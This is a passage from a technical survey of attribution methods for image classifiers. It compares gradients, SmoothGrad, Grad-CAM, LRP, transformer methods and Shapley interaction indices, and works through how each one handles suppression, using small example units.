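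In D, the ReLU outputs 0 along the entire path. At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), r − v equals −0.5α, which is never positive, so the integral of the gradient is zero. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem either, because the output is 0 at both ends and the attributions of (0, 0) sum to that difference.

A baseline of (0.5, 0), a half-red horizontal edge, does reveal the suppression. The output falls from 0.5 to 0 as the edge turns vertical, and the integrated gradients are (0, −0.5). But someone would have to suspect already that verticality matters to choose this baseline.

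Gradient-based attribution maps can therefore show weak suppression while missing strong suppression. At r = 1 and v = 0.5, verticality halves the output of D, and gradient times input assigns verticality −0.5. When verticality is strong enough to reduce the output to zero, the attribution to verticality is also zero.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, because the derivatives of a deep network fluctuate quickly from one input to the next. SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise ε to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages:

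$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the mean of f over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore also measures sensitivity, but over a wider neighbourhood. This holds only if the average keeps the gradients' signs. Some versions average absolute values, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

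SmoothGrad can reveal suppression that the plain gradient misses, because adding noise to the input can activate an inactive ReLU. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to *r* and *v*, and allow values outside the range from 0 to 1. For D at (0.5, 1), *r* is greater than *v* in about 24% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives (0.24, −0.24), with the correct sign for verticality. At (1, 1), it gives (0.08, 0.08) for R and (0.92, 0.92) for C. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no copies cross a kink, and all the values return to the plain gradients. The amount of noise therefore largely determines whether the suppression appears, and the user cannot work out from the model how much to add.

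### Grad-CAM and cancellation across channels

Grad-CAM works with the channels of a late convolutional layer instead of pixels. Let A^k be the map of channel *k*, with Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the channel maps using these weights, and removes negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

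The software then enlarges the grid, often only 7 by 7, to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM was meant to show which parts of an image a network uses as evidence for a chosen class, and its maps are much less noisy than pixel gradients. In general, its values are neither pure sensitivities nor shares of the class score. But if the network averages each channel over all positions and then applies one linear layer, the values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from the bias.

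Conflicting evidence cancels when Grad-CAM sums over channels. Suppose one channel responds to snouts and has a weight of +1 for "dog", another responds to horns and has a weight of −1, and both have an activation of 3 at the same position. The sum there is 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for a patch of blank wall that activates neither channel. If the horn activation is 4, the sum is −1, which the final ReLU also turns into 0. The ReLU is meant to keep only regions that support the class, so the map doesn't distinguish net evidence against the class from no evidence.

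Leaving out the ReLU would restore the −1 but not the two threes, which are visible only in the weighted channel maps before summing. Pixel gradients have a similar limitation because the chain rule also adds up the paths through all the channels. If a pixel excites both channels equally, its gradient is zero. This correctly measures the output's sensitivity to the pixel but doesn't show the conflict inside the network.

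Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a separate problem in the averaging of gradients over positions. Take a single channel with activations of 1 and 2 at two positions, and let the class score weight these positions by 3 and −1. The score is 3 − 2 = 1. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM returns (1, 2), which is highest at the position that lowers the score. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

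$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives (3, −2), the actual terms of the score. Draelos and Carin prove that the result always matches the terms of the score at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The match is not guaranteed for networks that end in several fully connected layers.

HiResCAM still adds up the channels, so the snout and the horns still cancel to 0. It also gives the same map as Grad-CAM in networks that average each channel over positions before the final layer, because every position in a channel then has the same weight. These networks include ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet (the InceptionV1 network of the earlier sections).

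People may not notice when a Grad-CAM map is inaccurate. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, each with one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers rated the Grad-CAM highlights as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. The networks in this test ended in one fully connected layer, so the less appealing HiResCAM maps were the accurate ones.

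### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself rather than following its derivative. It starts with a relevance equal to f(x) at the output and passes this backwards, one layer at a time. If zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

so each unit hands its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called *conservation*, and the relevances of the pixels therefore add up to f(x). Because the denominator can come close to zero, a variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to it. Another variant, the γ-rule, boosts positive contributions. Users often apply different rules in different layers.

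LRP is less distinct from the other methods than it looks. In a ReLU network without biases, the ε-rule in every layer gives essentially the same result as gradient times input. With biases, the result depends on how the rule treats them and even on how the network is wired. Unit R shows this, because at least two small ReLU networks compute it exactly:

$$R = \max(0,\,r+v) - \max(0,\,r+v-1) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-r-v)$$

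Suppose the ε-rule passes relevance only to inputs and not to biases. On a red vertical edge, the left network's attributions are then (0.5, 0.5). The right network's single hidden unit outputs zero, so the rule passes nothing back through it and the attributions are (0, 0). Plain gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so they give both networks the same attributions.

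### Methods for vision transformers

Recent comparisons show which methods researchers consider worth testing on vision transformers, though not how often practitioners use them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. The 13 methods include all the ones above except DeepLIFT, FullGrad and HiResCAM, with LRP in a version adapted to attention. They also include attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information flows between patches. Attention rollout doesn't use a class score, so it gives the same map for every class.

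Nishankar and colleagues' results suggest that a method's performance on convolutional networks is a poor predictor of its performance on transformers. One test checks whether the highest value in the map falls inside a box around the object, which a random pixel would do 61% of the time. Grad-CAM passed on 98% of images for a ResNet and 93% for a standard vision transformer, but only 55% for a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Across the eight classifiers, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35. The benchmark measures the location of attributions but not their sign, because the team took absolute values before scoring.

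#### LRP through attention

Ordinary LRP rules assume fixed weights, but attention computes its weights from the image. For each patch, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one patch's query with another's key gives a score Z, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights A, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by A. The network therefore multiplies two quantities, A and the values, that both depend on the image.

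AttnLRP, the version that Nishankar and colleagues tested, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. It then approximates the softmax by a straight line around its current inputs. For one row of attention weights, their formula for the relevance of the scores simplifies to

$$R_{Z_j} = Z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

A score therefore gets relevance only if its attention weight received more or less than its proportional share of the total. The last step splits this relevance equally between queries and keys. So AttnLRP assigns relevance to pixels both for what they contribute and for how they affect the model's attention. The equal splits are a convention, like the (0.5, 0.5) for a product of two inputs.

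These rules cover only standard attention. According to *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes an extension, earlier versions applied to other transformer designs either stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning.

#### DAVE

A 2026 method takes a different approach and removes part of the gradient. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the observation that every layer of a vision transformer can be written as

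$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

where B is a bias and L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on the input. In an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. In an activation function of the form x·φ(x), which transformers often use in place of a ReLU, L(X) is the gate φ(x). By the product rule, the derivative of the layer has two parts:

$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)\,X$$

Wróbel and colleagues call L(X) the *effective transformation*, because it is what the layer does to this input. The other part, the *operator variation*, measures how the operation would change with the input. It can be much larger than the effective transformation even when the operation is nearly constant. For example, the gate φ(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 its operator variation ranges from about −10 to 10.

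DAVE discards the operator variation by treating the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. If there are no biases, the effective transformation times the input then adds up exactly to the output.

What remains often contains a grid pattern, because the model cuts every image into patches at the same places. DAVE therefore computes the map for 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height. It reverses each alteration on the resulting map and averages. Patterns that belong to the object move with it and survive, while patterns tied to the patch grid blur out. Each copy also gets random noise, as in SmoothGrad. With τ for the alteration and W for the effective transformation of the whole network, the result is

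$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\,W\big(\tau(X+\varepsilon)\big)\Big]\odot X$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

To test this, Wróbel and colleagues built 500 two-by-two grids of photographs from different classes and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. An even spread would score 25%. On DeiT-III, one of four standard transformers in the test, DAVE scored 66%, AttnLRP 54% and gradient times input 30%. DAVE's lead over the next-best method was under two percentage points on two of the other models. These figures come from a preprint by DAVE's developers.

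Discarding the operator variation leaves out any contribution a pixel makes by directing the model's attention to another patch, which AttnLRP is designed to count. Averaging over the altered copies may recover some of this contribution.

DAVE's decomposition also wouldn't change the gradient-times-input attributions of the artificial units C, R and D, so the suppressed unit D would still get (0, 0) before the averaging. A ReLU's gate is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change under small changes of input, so the operator variation is zero and the effective transformation equals the plain gradient. The noise might open D's ReLU in some copies, as it does in SmoothGrad, but the grid test counts only positive attribution, so it can't show whether DAVE detects suppression.

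## How can support and suppression be told apart in one image?

The opposed unit D = max(0, r − v) outputs 0 for both a red vertical edge and a blank wall. The wall has no effect on the unit, but in the edge image redness raises it and verticality lowers it again. Most of the maps in the previous section don't show this difference, because they either differentiate through a closed ReLU or add the two effects together. It is better to keep separate totals for everything that raises the unit and everything that lowers it.

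### Inhibiting images and tense images

Researchers usually study a unit through the images that excite it most. The counterpart for suppression is the set of images that give the unit its lowest value before the ReLU, which Hamblin and colleagues call maximally inhibiting images. These images may not reveal where suppression affects the output because, as the first section explained, a negative weight doesn't change the output on an image that doesn't excite the unit. For D, the most inhibiting image is a grey vertical edge, and D would output 0 there even without its negative weight for verticality.

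The weight does affect D's output on a red vertical edge, which would be 1 without it. Hamblin and colleagues use the term *maximally tense images* for images like this, which both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit. They argue that we should look at these images to learn what a negative weight is for.

Inhibiting images are also hard for people to interpret. In the first layer of InceptionV1, they look roughly like the exciting images with the colours swapped, so orange above black becomes black above orange. In late layers, the two sets seem unrelated. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 48 people, using 15 features each from an early, a middle and a late layer. Participants saw six exciting images for a feature, then tried to pick another exciting image and the most inhibiting image from a set of nine. They identified the exciting image well in all three layers, but were significantly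 better at identifying the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the other two.

### Splitting the attribution in two

To find tense images, Hamblin and colleagues apply gradient times input to a hidden layer rather than to pixels. Let **h** be the activations of an earlier layer and f the value of the unit or logit. Each entry of **h** gets the attribution

$$S_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

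They then add up the positive and negative entries separately:

$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(0, S_i), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(0, -S_i)$$

The difference E⁺ − E⁻ is the ordinary total, and an image is tense if both sums are large. For a unit, f is the value *before* its own ReLU, so a closed ReLU at the unit doesn't hide the suppression. (A closed ReLU somewhere between the earlier layer and the unit still would.) If we treat *r* and *v* as the activations of the earlier layer, D gives:

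| Edge | Output of D | E⁺ | E⁻ | E⁺ − E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey, horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, horizontal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grey, vertical | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| red, vertical | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four edges produce the same output, and the pair (E⁺, E⁻) is different for each of them.

The split is informative only if the attributions are related to the value of f. To test this, Hamblin and colleagues computed E⁺ − E⁻ through every ReLU layer for 20 random logits in several classifiers, using all the ImageNet validation images. The correlation between this difference and the logit was close to its maximum for most layers. It dropped in networks with batch normalisation, a common kind of layer that rescales activations. It also fell in very early layers and collapsed at the pixels, which is a good reason to compute the split at a middle or late layer rather than on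 the image itself.

The check has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so the check can miss biases such as the −1 in the conjunctive unit C, which appears in neither E⁺ nor E⁻. More importantly, it tests only the total. Adding 5 to both E⁺ and E⁻ would leave the total unchanged, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show whether the amount of tension is meaningful.

### A curve detector in InceptionV1

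Hamblin and colleagues applied the split to unit mixed3b:379 of InceptionV1, one of the curve detectors that earlier researchers had studied in detail. They computed E⁺ and E⁻ in the preceding layer for the ImageNet validation images. Images with high E⁺ and low E⁻ contained curves at the unit's preferred orientation, and images with low E⁺ and high E⁻ contained curves at the opposing orientation. Both values were close to zero for patches of uniform colour.

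The images with both high excitation and high inhibition came in two kinds. In the first, which is easy to understand, the excitation and inhibition came from different places, such as a preferred curve in the usual position and an opposing curve elsewhere in the unit's field of view. In the second, both came from the same place, where some channels of the preceding layer excited the unit and others inhibited it.

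To see which kind an image is, one can keep two maps and sum over the channels at each position (i, j):

$$\varphi^{\pm}_{ij} = \sum_c \max(0, \pm S_{c,ij})$$

For the snout and horns that cancelled to 0 in Grad-CAM, the excitation and inhibition maps give 3 and 3, compared with 0 and 0 for a blank wall. Hamblin and colleagues draw both maps in one picture, with red for excitation, blue for inhibition and green where they coincide. They also use one colour scale for all images, so the map of an irrelevant image stays blank. Many heatmaps are rescaled separately for each image, so some region lights up even when none is relevant.

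A green spot still doesn't tell anyone *what* excites and inhibits the unit there. For that, Hamblin and colleagues synthesise one picture for each side. They take the positive attributions as a target direction **S** and adjust an image *x* to maximise

$$(\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{S})\;\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(x),\mathbf{S}\big)^p$$

where **h**(x) is the layer's activation vector for the image and *p* sets how much the angle counts. The dot product alone would reward an image that simply drives all the activations up, and the cosine keeps them pointing in the right direction. The procedure is then repeated with the sizes of the negative attributions as the target. Starting from noise gives a picture of the exciting or inhibiting pattern by itself, and starting from the original photograph exaggerates that pattern where it occurs.

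These pictures are optimised for the earlier layer, so they might not have affected the unit in question. Hamblin and colleagues checked this with 20 random units in each of five layers, using ten tense images per unit. The "excitatory" pictures raised the units' activations and the "inhibitory" ones lowered them.

They also made an atlas of the ways images excite and inhibit one unit. They selected the 10,000 images with the largest attributions out of 100,000, placed images with similar attributions close together, and synthesised a picture for each region. If we look only at the image that drives unit mixed3b:9 lowest, low frequencies (smooth, blurry areas) seem to suppress it. The atlas shows where these inhibiting patterns meet exciting ones and keep the unit's response moderate.

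### Tension without a relevant feature

The main caveat is that superposition can produce large E⁺ and E⁻ on an image that contains nothing relevant to the unit. The absolute-value networks from the first section show how this happens.

An exact network uses the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so each of the six inputs needs two hidden units of its own. If input 1 is on, one of its hidden units turns on and excites output 1. That unit has no weight to any other output, so E⁺ and E⁻ are zero for the other outputs.

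With fewer than twelve hidden units, inputs have to share them. Suppose input 1 turns on two shared hidden units at strength 1, and output 2 needs a weight of +1 on the first for its own computation. Input 1 would then wrongly excite output 2. The network can fix this with a weight of −1 on the second hidden unit, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Output 2 is now correct, but it has E⁺ = 1 and E⁻ = 1, the same values as D on a red vertical edge, even though both terms come from one unrelated input rather than from two properties that the unit compares.

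These numbers are only an illustration, but Hamblin and colleagues found similar excitation and inhibition at unrelated outputs when they turned on one input at a time in their smaller networks. The networks had learned from data in which each input was zero 99% of the time, so their errors grew as more inputs were on at once.

Tension can occur without superposition. In the first section, a cat face had the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a car front the direction (−0.71, 0.71), which are at right angles. If a later unit reads the car-front direction while the image shows only a cat face, its two terms are −0.5 and +0.5. These correctly sum to 0, but E⁺ and E⁻ are both 0.5. If we rotated the two directions back onto the unit axes, both terms would be zero. So E⁺ and E⁻ depend on the axes we use to calculate the terms, but their difference doesn't.

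In a toy network, we can separate useful suppression from this kind of cancellation because we know what each output is supposed to compute. Nobody knows this for a unit in InceptionV1. Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect sign. If an image is tense because its features overlap with many others, it should be tense for many units at once. They took *n* units in a layer, picked the *m* most tense images for each, and computed

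$$U = \frac{\text{number of different images picked}}{n\,m}$$

U is 1 if no two units share an image and 1/n if all n units share the same images. U stayed near 1 throughout the network for the most exciting images of 20 random units per layer, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for the most tense images. Some images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. These mostly showed one plain subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle.

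This fits superposition, but a dog's face could also contain real evidence both for and against the animals that many units detect, since it has eyes and fur like other animals but a different snout. The measure is probably best used to filter out images that are tense for nearly every unit in the layer, since they are a poor basis for a claim about any one unit.

### Suppressors that are missing from the image

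The split covers only features present in the image. A photograph of an Irish setter normally has no spaniel in it, so no attribution for that photograph can show that spaniel features would lower the "Irish setter" score. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose non-target attribution, which computes the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where features that suppress it are more likely to occur.

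Their simplest test uses a small hand-built network that detects motion. One output has a weight of +1 for left-to-right motion and −1 for right-to-left motion, so it works like unit D, with motion in place of colour and orientation. For a left-to-right sequence, integrated gradients highlighted only the motion that excites this output. When a sequence also contained right-to-left motion, the method gave that motion a negative attribution.

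Hesse and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss maximally inhibiting images entirely. For each channel in the last layer of three ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 images that excited it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that excited the channel least. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-50 were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, and a vision transformer showed a smaller drop. This doesn't contradict the argument about ReLUs, because pasting an inhibiting patch into an exciting image produces a tense image, where the negative weights have excitation to cancel.

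The experiment changes the image and measures the result, so it is better evidence of suppression than an attribution. It doesn't show whether the suppression serves a purpose, because interference from superposition could also lower an activation. In three examples from Hesse and colleagues, the inhibiting patches came from classes related to the one the channel helps to recognise, such as Leonbergers for a channel that matters for Border collies. That looks like useful suppression, but they judged it by eye.

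Missing a suppressor can lead to errors in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it. A common remedy penalises the model during training if the patch receives attribution for "benign". The resulting model still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch added, apparently because the patch suppressed the "malignant" score. When they also penalised the patch's attribution for "malignant", the share recognised rose to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data.

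### Signed maps for vision transformers

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026) introduced in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, produces a map with both signs for a vision transformer. It works with the attention that the model's summary vector pays to each patch *p*. In each layer *l* and attention head *h* (one of several attention computations that run in parallel), let α be the attention weight, **V** the patch's value vector, and **w** the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output for the summary vector. The map is

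$$M_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha^{(l)}_{h,p}\,\big(\mathbf{V}^{(l)}_{h,p}\cdot\mathbf{w}^{(l)}_{h}\big)$$

A patch gets a negative value if what it adds to the summary vector points in a direction that lowers the class score. BiCAM sums over the last two thirds of the layers and never applies a ReLU. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" had the opposite signs.

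BiCAM still gives each patch a single number, so it can show conflict between patches but not within one. If one head contributes +3 for a patch and another −3, the map shows 0. Su and Luo also divide the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, which makes the attention weights α more uniform than the ones the model used. The terms therefore don't sum to any value the model computed.

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with attention rollout, a version of LRP, and AG-CAM, which combines attention with gradients and nearly always scored closest to BiCAM. They measured localisation by turning each map into a mask and dividing the area it shares with the annotated object by the total area the two cover. They measured faithfulness by removing patches in order of importance, a method examined in a later section.

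| Dataset | Overlap, AG-CAM | Overlap, BiCAM | Faithfulness, AG-CAM | Faithfulness, BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO 2017 | 0.281 | 0.297 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

Photographs in VOC and COCO often contain several objects. For these two datasets, the table gives the overlap for the positive part of BiCAM's map. The negative part had an overlap with the *other* objects in the picture of 0.259 on VOC and 0.114 on COCO, so it tends to fall on competing objects, though loosely.

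BiCAM's leads in localisation are small, and Su and Luo chose its settings on VOC, one of the datasets in the comparison. Leaving the attention scores undivided lowered the overlap there from 0.370 to about 0.105, and using all the layers lowered it to 0.284. Both effects are far larger than BiCAM's lead of 0.014 over AG-CAM. On ImageNet, BiCAM marked 93% of the object's pixels, against 63% for AG-CAM, but only 59% of the pixels it marked belonged to the object, against 83% for AG-CAM. The scaling may partly explain the extra background. Su and Luo stretch every map to run from 0 to 1 and count values above 0.5 as object. If a signed map runs from −2 to 1, a patch that contributed nothing is scaled to 0.67 and counted as part of the object.

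BiCAM scored higher than AG-CAM on faithfulness on ImageNet because removing its lowest-ranked patches first hurt the model less. We should expect this from a signed map, since its lowest-ranked patches count against the class and the model doesn't need them to predict it. AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the patches whose removal hurts the model most.

#### The ratio as a detector of attacks

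Su and Luo also sum up each map in a positive-to-negative ratio:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \frac{\sum_p \max(0, M_p)}{\sum_p \max(0, -M_p) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They suspected that adversarial perturbations would upset the balance between support and suppression. On VOC photographs with at least two kinds of object, three standard attacks raised the ratio by 0.46 to 0.79 on average. As a detector of attacked images, the change in the ratio had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84. The AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

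The score is the ratio for the attacked image minus the ratio for the same image before the attack. A deployed detector receives a single image and has no clean copy to compare it with, so it would have to use the ratio itself. That ratio also varies between ordinary photographs. For example, a photograph of a lone dog on a lawn contains fewer things that count against "dog" than a street scene does. The AUROC for the raw ratio could therefore be much lower.

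It also isn't clear how the AUROC was calculated. The change in the ratio is zero by definition for a clean image, so an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the first attack raised the ratio in about 78% of images. But the average rise under that attack was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the ratio would have risen in about 97% of images if the rises followed a bell curve. Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and can look for a perturbation that leaves the ratio unchanged.

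### What do localisation scores reward?

BiCAM keeps the negative values and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) discards them, but both report better scores. Kim, Han and Kwak trace the activations at each position of a convolutional network back to the pixels they came from, a region they call the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). To make a map for a class, they score how much each position in the last convolutional layer supports it, subtract the position's average score across all classes, and set any negative result to zero. They then add up the pixel regions, using the resulting scores as weights.

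Kim and colleagues used 752 images to test what each step contributes. They measured localisation, the share of positive attribution that falls on the object, and fidelity, the correlation between the attribution of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are blacked out.

| Weights | Localisation, VGG16 | Fidelity, VGG16 | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 |
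|---|---|---|---|---|
| score as it is | 0.490 | 0.068 | 0.507 | 0.075 |
| minus class average | 0.404 | 0.071 | 0.439 | 0.078 |
| minus class average, negatives set to zero | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.576 | 0.082 |

Removing the counter-evidence raised localisation by about 0.14 to 0.16 and hardly changed fidelity. So the maps got much better at outlining the object without getting noticeably better at predicting what the model does. (At a correlation of about 0.07 to 0.08, none of them predicts it well.)

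A localisation score of this kind gives no credit for suppression. If a map for "dog" correctly assigns −4 to a cat beside the dog, the score is at best the same as if the map had left the cat out. A map that highlights the dog evenly and leaves the rest blank gets a perfect 1 for any model, including one that recognises dogs by their leads. For the biased skin-lesion classifier, an accurate map would score badly because it would highlight the colourful patch beside the lesion.

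Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the discarded terms matter. They represented a layer of ResNet-50 as a sum of concept directions and added these one by one, starting with those that most supported a concept in a later layer. The later concept sometimes became stronger than in the complete network, and returned to its normal level only after they added the concepts with negative attributions.

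The choice of score can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, evaluated several methods on a ResNet-50 with some scores that use the sign of an attribution and some that don't. SmoothGrad had a larger share of its positive attribution inside the object than integrated gradients (0.567 against 0.518). It also scored higher (0.165 against 0.080) on a test that restores and removes pixels in order of the attribution's size, ignoring its sign. When the same test ranked pixels by positive attribution only, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020, while integrated gradients fell only to 0.076. This is probably because SmoothGrad averages gradients and doesn't multiply them by the input. A positive gradient means that making the pixel brighter would raise the class score, which can be true even if the pixel's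 present colour lowers it.

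## How is an interaction between two features measured?

The maps in the last two sections each describe one image, so they can't show whether redness and verticality depend on each other. Testing that requires comparing several images.

### The two-by-two experiment

The smallest experiment of this kind uses four images, with both features, each feature alone, and neither. If f(r, v) is the output, the interaction is

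$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is the effect of verticality on a red edge, f(1,1) − f(1,0), minus its effect on a grey edge, f(0,1) − f(0,0).

| Unit | Neither | Red only | Vertical only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The interaction distinguishes the averaging unit A, the conjunctive unit C and the redundant unit R, which integrated gradients could not do. But R and the opposed unit D both get −1, R through redundancy and D through suppression. Only the four outputs show which case applies, so any report of an interaction should include them. *MultiSHAP* (2025), a method for models that take images and text, interprets a negative interaction as "conflict or redundancy", which is accurate but does not distinguish the two.

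The result also depends on how strong the features are. If "present" means a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, C outputs 0 for all four images and R outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so I is 0 for both.

The measured interaction also depends on whether we read the unit before or after its ReLU. Before the ReLU, D is r − v, and its four values, 0, 1, −1 and 0, give an interaction of 0. The same is true of C. Both units only add up evidence until the ReLU, which creates the whole interaction by setting negative values to 0.

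### A version with gratings

A trained network has no input for redness, so the experimenter has to put the features into pictures. Four gratings would be enough, with vertical and horizontal stripes on a black background, each in red and in grey. Taylor and Xu used a similar design with coloured bars, but they compared whole layers, whereas the four gratings give a value of I for every unit.

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves its pixels without changing their values, so the vertical and horizontal gratings match exactly in colour, contrast and stripe width. A uniform field would be a worse choice for "not vertical" because it also removes the contrast. A unit that responds to stripes at any angle would then seem to respond specifically to vertical ones.

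Luminance is harder to control. On a standard screen, pure red has about 21% of the luminance of white. Red stripes on black therefore have less contrast than light grey ones, and a unit that responds to bright vertical stripes of any colour would show an interaction between colour and orientation. A grey with the value 127 out of 255 has about the same luminance as pure red. But luminance is based on the sensitivity of the human eye, and a network's first filters weight red, green and blue differently. It is safer to repeat the experiment with many greys, from dark to light. A unit that ignores hue responds to red as it does to some shade of grey, so the interaction should disappear at that shade.

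Repeating the experiment at several contrasts would also help catch units like R that saturate only when the stimulus is strong. Averaging over stripe positions helps because many units respond only when a stripe falls in the right place. Green gratings of the same luminance would show whether a unit needs red or responds to any colour.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the calculation as adding the features one by one in a random order. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, so the value for redness is

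$$\phi_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]$$

For D, adding redness first raises the output by 1, and then adding verticality lowers it by 1. If verticality is added first, neither step changes the output. The averages are 0.5 for redness and −0.5 for verticality. For A, C and R, both averages are 0.5.

Rearranging the formula shows why these three units look the same:

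$$\phi_r = \big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Each feature gets the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction. For redness, that is 0.5 + 0 in A, 0 + 0.5 in C and 1 − 0.5 in R.

Shapley values detect the suppression in D that integrated gradients missed. With r = 0.5 and v = 1, the Shapley values are (0.25, −0.25), because one of the two orders passes through a red horizontal edge.

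### Indices that keep the pairs

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other features are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues write the four-image formula for features *i* and *j* when a set T of other features is already there:

$$\delta_{ij}F(T) = F(T\cup\{i,j\}) - F(T\cup\{i\}) - F(T\cup\{j\}) + F(T)$$

An interaction index averages this quantity over the possible sets T, and the main indices differ in how they weight them.

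The *Shapley interaction index* treats the pair as a single player. It averages δ over random orderings of the players, computing δ each time for the set that comes before the pair. The result equals the Shapley value of *i* when *j* is always present, minus its Shapley value when *j* is always absent. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the single-feature values and interactions then don't sum to the change in output. For C they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2, although the output is 1.

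The *Shapley-Taylor index*, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, does sum correctly. It assigns a single feature only the effect that feature has when no others are present. It assigns a pair the average of δ over random orderings of the features, where T is the set of features that come before both members of the pair.

| Unit | Shapley values (r, v) | Shapley-Taylor (r, v, pair) |
|---|---|---|
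| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1) |
| R | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, −1) |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, −1) |

With two features, the Shapley-Taylor numbers and f(0,0) together contain the same information as the four outputs, so all four units are different.

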